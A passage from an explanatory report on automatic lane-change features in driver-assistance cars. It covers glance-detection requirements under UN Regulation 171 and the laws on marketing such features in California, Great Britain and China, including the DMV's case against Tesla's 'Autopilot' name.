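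A car could also prompt the driver to check the next lane. Regulation 171 requires systems to tell drivers when they need to do something specific, and gives the example "check indirect vision devices", meaning mirrors or the cameras and screens that replace them. Such a prompt would be much more useful before a lane change than a general reminder to watch the road, but it can't confirm on its own that the driver looked.

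IIHS's ratings don't test whether the driver looks at the next lane. According to IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), engineers run each of the other tests three times, but the lane-change test only documents what kind of lane-change function the car has. A car that waits for the driver's approval satisfies IIHS's principle even if the driver approves without looking, as some did in the Japanese simulator. The UN draft's gaze condition is a more direct safeguard if authorities enforce it as a requirement to check the next lane.

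Some systems can already detect when a driver looks at the exterior mirror. BMW's glance confirmation relies on this, but drivers can use the indicator instead, so it doesn't guarantee a check before every lane change. The Ford system in the San Antonio crash didn't count a look at the mirror as attention.

Looking over a shoulder is the most thorough check of the next lane, but it may be the hardest for a camera to recognise because the camera can lose sight of the driver's eyes. Regulation 171 prohibits a car from leaving its lane while the system can't determine whether the driver is visually disengaged. A driver who looks over a shoulder could therefore prevent the lane change, unless the system can recognise the head movement.

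Errors like this would make a compulsory glance annoying as well as useful. Suppose that a driver looks at the correct mirror before 80% of lane changes. The camera recognises 90% of these looks, but in 5% of the cases without one it wrongly registers a look. If the car refuses to move unless it registers a look, then out of every 100 proposed changes:

- 72 go ahead after a real check (80 × 0.9)
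- 1 goes ahead without one (20 × 0.05)
- 19 don't go ahead because the driver didn't look
- 8 don't go ahead even though the driver did look

The share of completed lane changes that the driver hasn't checked falls from 20% to 1.4%. But if the car proposes 20 changes a week, it would also refuse a change that the driver had checked about three times every two weeks. A manufacturer could reduce those refusals by accepting shorter or less precise glances, but the car would then make more unchecked lane changes.

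## What may carmakers say when they sell these features?

Laws on selling partial driving automation mainly prohibit companies from suggesting that a car drives itself. Most of them probably don't apply to the claim "It changes lanes for you", because it describes a single manoeuvre. California's statute comes closest to applying, because it also covers claims about functions that a feature doesn't have.

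| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach "it changes lanes for you"? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Vehicle Code section 24011.5 | Names and marketing descriptions | Arguably | In force |
| Great Britain, restricted terms | Eight listed terms and their variations | No | Starts on 7 January 2027 |
| Great Britain, confusing communications | Any wording or image used in selling | Only if the rest of the advertisement suggests that the car drives itself | Enacted in 2024, needs no list of terms |
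| China, ministry rules | Names and marketing | Probably not | Issued in February and April 2025 |
| UN Regulation No 171, introduction | Terms that national authorities have found misleading | No | A recommendation, in a text in force since September 2024 |

### California's statute

Section 24011.5 of the California Vehicle Code bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial driving automation feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. It also bars language implying that the feature "otherwise has functionality not actually included", as quoted by Motor1.

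The words about functionality could apply to lane changes. Suppose an advertisement leads buyers to think the car checks the next lane so reliably that they don't need to look. No Level 2 system is that reliable, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the advertisement implies a function the car lacks. The carmaker could reasonably reply that the car does check the lane and that the advertisement doesn't promise any particular reliability.

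Sellers must also give the buyer a distinct notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limitations, both when they deliver the car and when a software update adds such a feature. An owner whose car gains automatic lane changing through an update may therefore be entitled to an explanation before using it. But a new buyer gets the notice on delivery, after seeing the advertising and deciding to buy.

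### The case against "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought the best-known case about feature names. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website from May 2021. The DMV objected to these names and to a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla advertised them this way or when the DMV ruled.

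Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by not acting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also argued that the Constitution protected its speech. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) adds that Tesla pointed to its many disclosures and said "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do in the future.

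After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla over the names "Full Self-Driving" and "Autopilot". The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual" and said "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. "Autopilot" has an innocent reading, since pilots supervise an aircraft's autopilot, but the judge still ruled against it. The "Autopilot" finding matters more for lane-change advertising, because "It changes lanes for you" also has both an innocent reading and a misleading one.

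The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already switched to the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*).

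Tesla has nevertheless sued in California's Superior Court to overturn the ruling, according to Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. It had earlier objected that "not one single customer came forward", as O'Kane (2025) reported in *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because a driver who believes a misleading name has no reason to complain about it. Electrek, which is openly hostile to the lawsuit, reports that Tesla's own poll found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names.

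The case does little to settle which true but incomplete statements a company may make. The DMV's announcements tie the violation to the two names, and the statement about trips "with no action required" was false rather than incomplete.

In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian Tesla customers bring class actions over self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The customers objected to a website statement that their cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before buying. They didn't decide whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to rehear the case. A claim about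 lane changes would raise the same obstacle to a class action if some buyers read it online and others heard it from a salesperson.

### Two criminal offences in Great Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes some marketing a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Directors and managers can be personally liable if they agreed to the offence or caused it through neglect.

One offence is to use a restricted term when selling a car that the government hasn't authorised as self-driving. The eight restricted terms include "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", according to Pinsent Masons' *Car makers face ‘self-driving’ marketing restrictions in Britain*. The government made the regulations on 1 July 2026, according to the UK Parliament's record of the *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026). They take effect on 7 January 2027, according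 to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

Adding a qualifier to a restricted term doesn't avoid this offence. Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" satisfied California's DMV, but the name would still contain a restricted term in Great Britain. The Act excuses a term only if nobody could reasonably connect it with automation, as in "self-drive van for hire", or in a few other cases, such as advertising aimed only at people abroad.

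Restricting specific words can also have odd results. Morgan Lewis (2026) lists "automated" by itself as a restricted term. Read literally, the law could prohibit "automated lane change" in an advertisement for a Level 2 car but allow "it changes lanes for you", although the buyer learns no more from that phrase about who must check. It's less clear whether "automatic", as in GM's Automatic Lane Change, counts as a variation of "automated". If it did, advertisements for automatic gearboxes could also be illegal, so a court would have good reason to read the list more narrowly.

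The other offence covers any business communication, whatever its wording, that is likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2025) gives the example of an advertisement that shows such a car operating without a driver, even if the advertisement is ostensibly for insurance. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026) reports that the government left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to this offence instead of listing them as protected terms. A carmaker can't defend itself by proving that its car drives well on its own, because the Act treats every unauthorised car as unable to do so.

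This offence could apply to the slogan "it changes lanes for you" beside a picture of a driver reading a book. Without the picture, the slogan would probably be legal. The offence doesn't cover the mistake made by many participants in the AAA Foundation's experiment, who knew they had to watch the road but overestimated what the car could detect beside it.

Both offences apply only to people acting in the course of business, so an owner who, for fun, posts a video of himself playing cards at the wheel commits neither.

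### China's rules and the UN recommendation

In February 2025, according to the Department for Transport, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology prohibited companies from naming or marketing driver assistance in a way that suggested it could be used as autonomous driving. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 using a driver-assistance mode was involved in a crash that killed three students. On 16 April, the ministry issued guidance against advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" and "intelligent driving".

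Xiaomi then renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro" and replaced "autonomous driving" with "assisted driving" on its website. China's February rule isn't limited to a list of words, but like the British offence of confusing drivers, it targets the presentation of driver assistance as autonomous driving. So a plain statement that the car changes lanes would probably comply.

In the introduction to UN Regulation No 171, UNECE calls for "a balanced marketing policy" so that drivers don't overestimate these systems. Under paragraph 16, companies "should not" promote them with terms that national authorities have found misleading. This is a recommendation, since UNECE uses "shall" for binding requirements, and it applies only after a national authority has found a term misleading. Because it refers to terms, it fits "Autopilot" much better than a sentence about lane changes.

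Regulators may have more influence while a company is waiting for their approval. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla began using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites to help secure approval for its system. Tesla kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site. Dutch regulators had approved the system under the old name in April, but stated that a car with it "is not self-driving".

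### Overall impression and the footnote

Under advertising law, regulators can find an advertisement misleading even if every sentence in it is accurate. They usually consider what an ordinary person would take from the whole advertisement, including its pictures, layout and small print. American lawyers call this the net impression.

Britain's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), describes its own test in a response to the government's consultation (ASA, 2025). It asks whether an advertisement would lead the average consumer to make a decision about a product that they wouldn't otherwise have made, such as buying it or clicking for more details. It assumes this consumer is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The advertiser has to show that the advertisement complies.

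This test could cover a misleading omission about lane changes, for example if buyers paid for the feature because they thought they would no longer have to check their mirrors. But it is designed to protect people's choices as consumers, and a driver who would have bought the car anyway and then stops looking over their shoulder suffers a different kind of harm. The ASA acknowledged that the new offences go further because they are meant to protect public safety. It also asked the government to explain what would count as confusing people.

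The average consumer's understanding of a marketing claim is a poor guide to safety if a minority misunderstands it. In a 2018 survey cited by the Department for Transport, 18% of British motorists thought that a car marketed as capable of automatic steering, braking and acceleration let them "sit back and relax". Such a description can be accurate and avoid the word "self-driving". Because the other 82% did not think this, a regulator might conclude that the average consumer understands the description, even though the 18% are a large group of drivers who might relax at motorway speed.

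Whether a disclaimer corrects a misleading claim depends on whether it clarifies the claim or contradicts it. The DMV argued in 2022 that Tesla's disclaimers contradicted its claims and didn't cure the violation, according to The Drive. Someone who reads "Full Self-Driving" and then a note that the car isn't autonomous has to decide which to believe. The judge later found the name misleading because the belief it encourages is wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", as quoted by Daily Dot.

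A footnote that says "check the next lane first" adds to the headline "it changes lanes for you" without contradicting it, so it has a better chance of satisfying the law than the usual reminder to pay attention.

Even a good footnote works only if people read it. UNECE concedes that neither its regulation nor the approval authorities can guarantee that drivers review and understand the information they receive. In research for the Department for Transport, an advanced driving instructor said that drivers "rarely engage fully with the manufacturer's instructions". Putting the check in the headline would avoid this problem.

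### The makers' case

Carmakers can fairly say that the car changes lanes itself, because it finds a gap, steers across and settles in the new lane. A buyer comparing two models needs to know which one can do this. No advertisement lists everything the driver must do. An advertisement for cruise control doesn't mention steering, and few people conclude that they can let go of the wheel.

Carmakers also give warnings on their websites, in the manual and on the dashboard. Tesla said on its website that its features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

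Vague wording can mislead too. "Assisted lane change" could mean that the car only warns the driver, or that it does all the steering. A driver who expects a warning may mistake the car's first sideways movement for a fault. "Assisted driving" is even vaguer, because it fits both a car that stays in its lane and one that overtakes without the driver's confirmation. The Department for Transport acknowledges that the official vocabulary is also confusing, since few people would guess that "driving automation" includes driver assistance while "automated driving" does not.

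These are good arguments for keeping descriptions clear, but they don't justify leaving out what the driver must still do. Cruise control is also a poor comparison, because a driver who lets go of the wheel soon feels the car drift but usually notices nothing after skipping the mirror check.

### Did new names change what drivers believe?

Regulators have changed the names of these features without publishing evidence of how the new names affected what drivers believe. The DMV's announcements about Tesla include no survey of drivers before and after the change. The Department for Transport's account of Xiaomi's renaming describes what companies and their sales staff now say, but it doesn't include such a survey either.

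Before Britain had its rules, surveys found that about half of drivers there mistakenly believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. The figure was 53% in 2018 and 52% in 2022, when the research organisation Thatcham repeated the survey with 2,000 car owners. Among those aged 17 to 25, it was 77% in 2022. The 2018 survey covered 1,567 people in seven countries. If about a seventh of them were British, the margin of error on the change is about 7 percentage points, so the two surveys could have missed a moderate shift. Both surveys also covered only beliefs about self-driving in general. A new name for a feature could correct those beliefs while drivers still trusted the car to check the next lane.

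It would be hard to show that a new name changed what drivers believe. Xiaomi renamed its system after a widely reported fatal crash, and the crash alone may have made drivers more cautious. Electrek reports that Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, so the name and the product disappeared together. Tesla's system is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, but comparing drivers in the two places may not isolate the effect of the name either. According to the Dutch regulators, the version they approved is more restrictive than the American one, so its drivers may trust it less for that reason.
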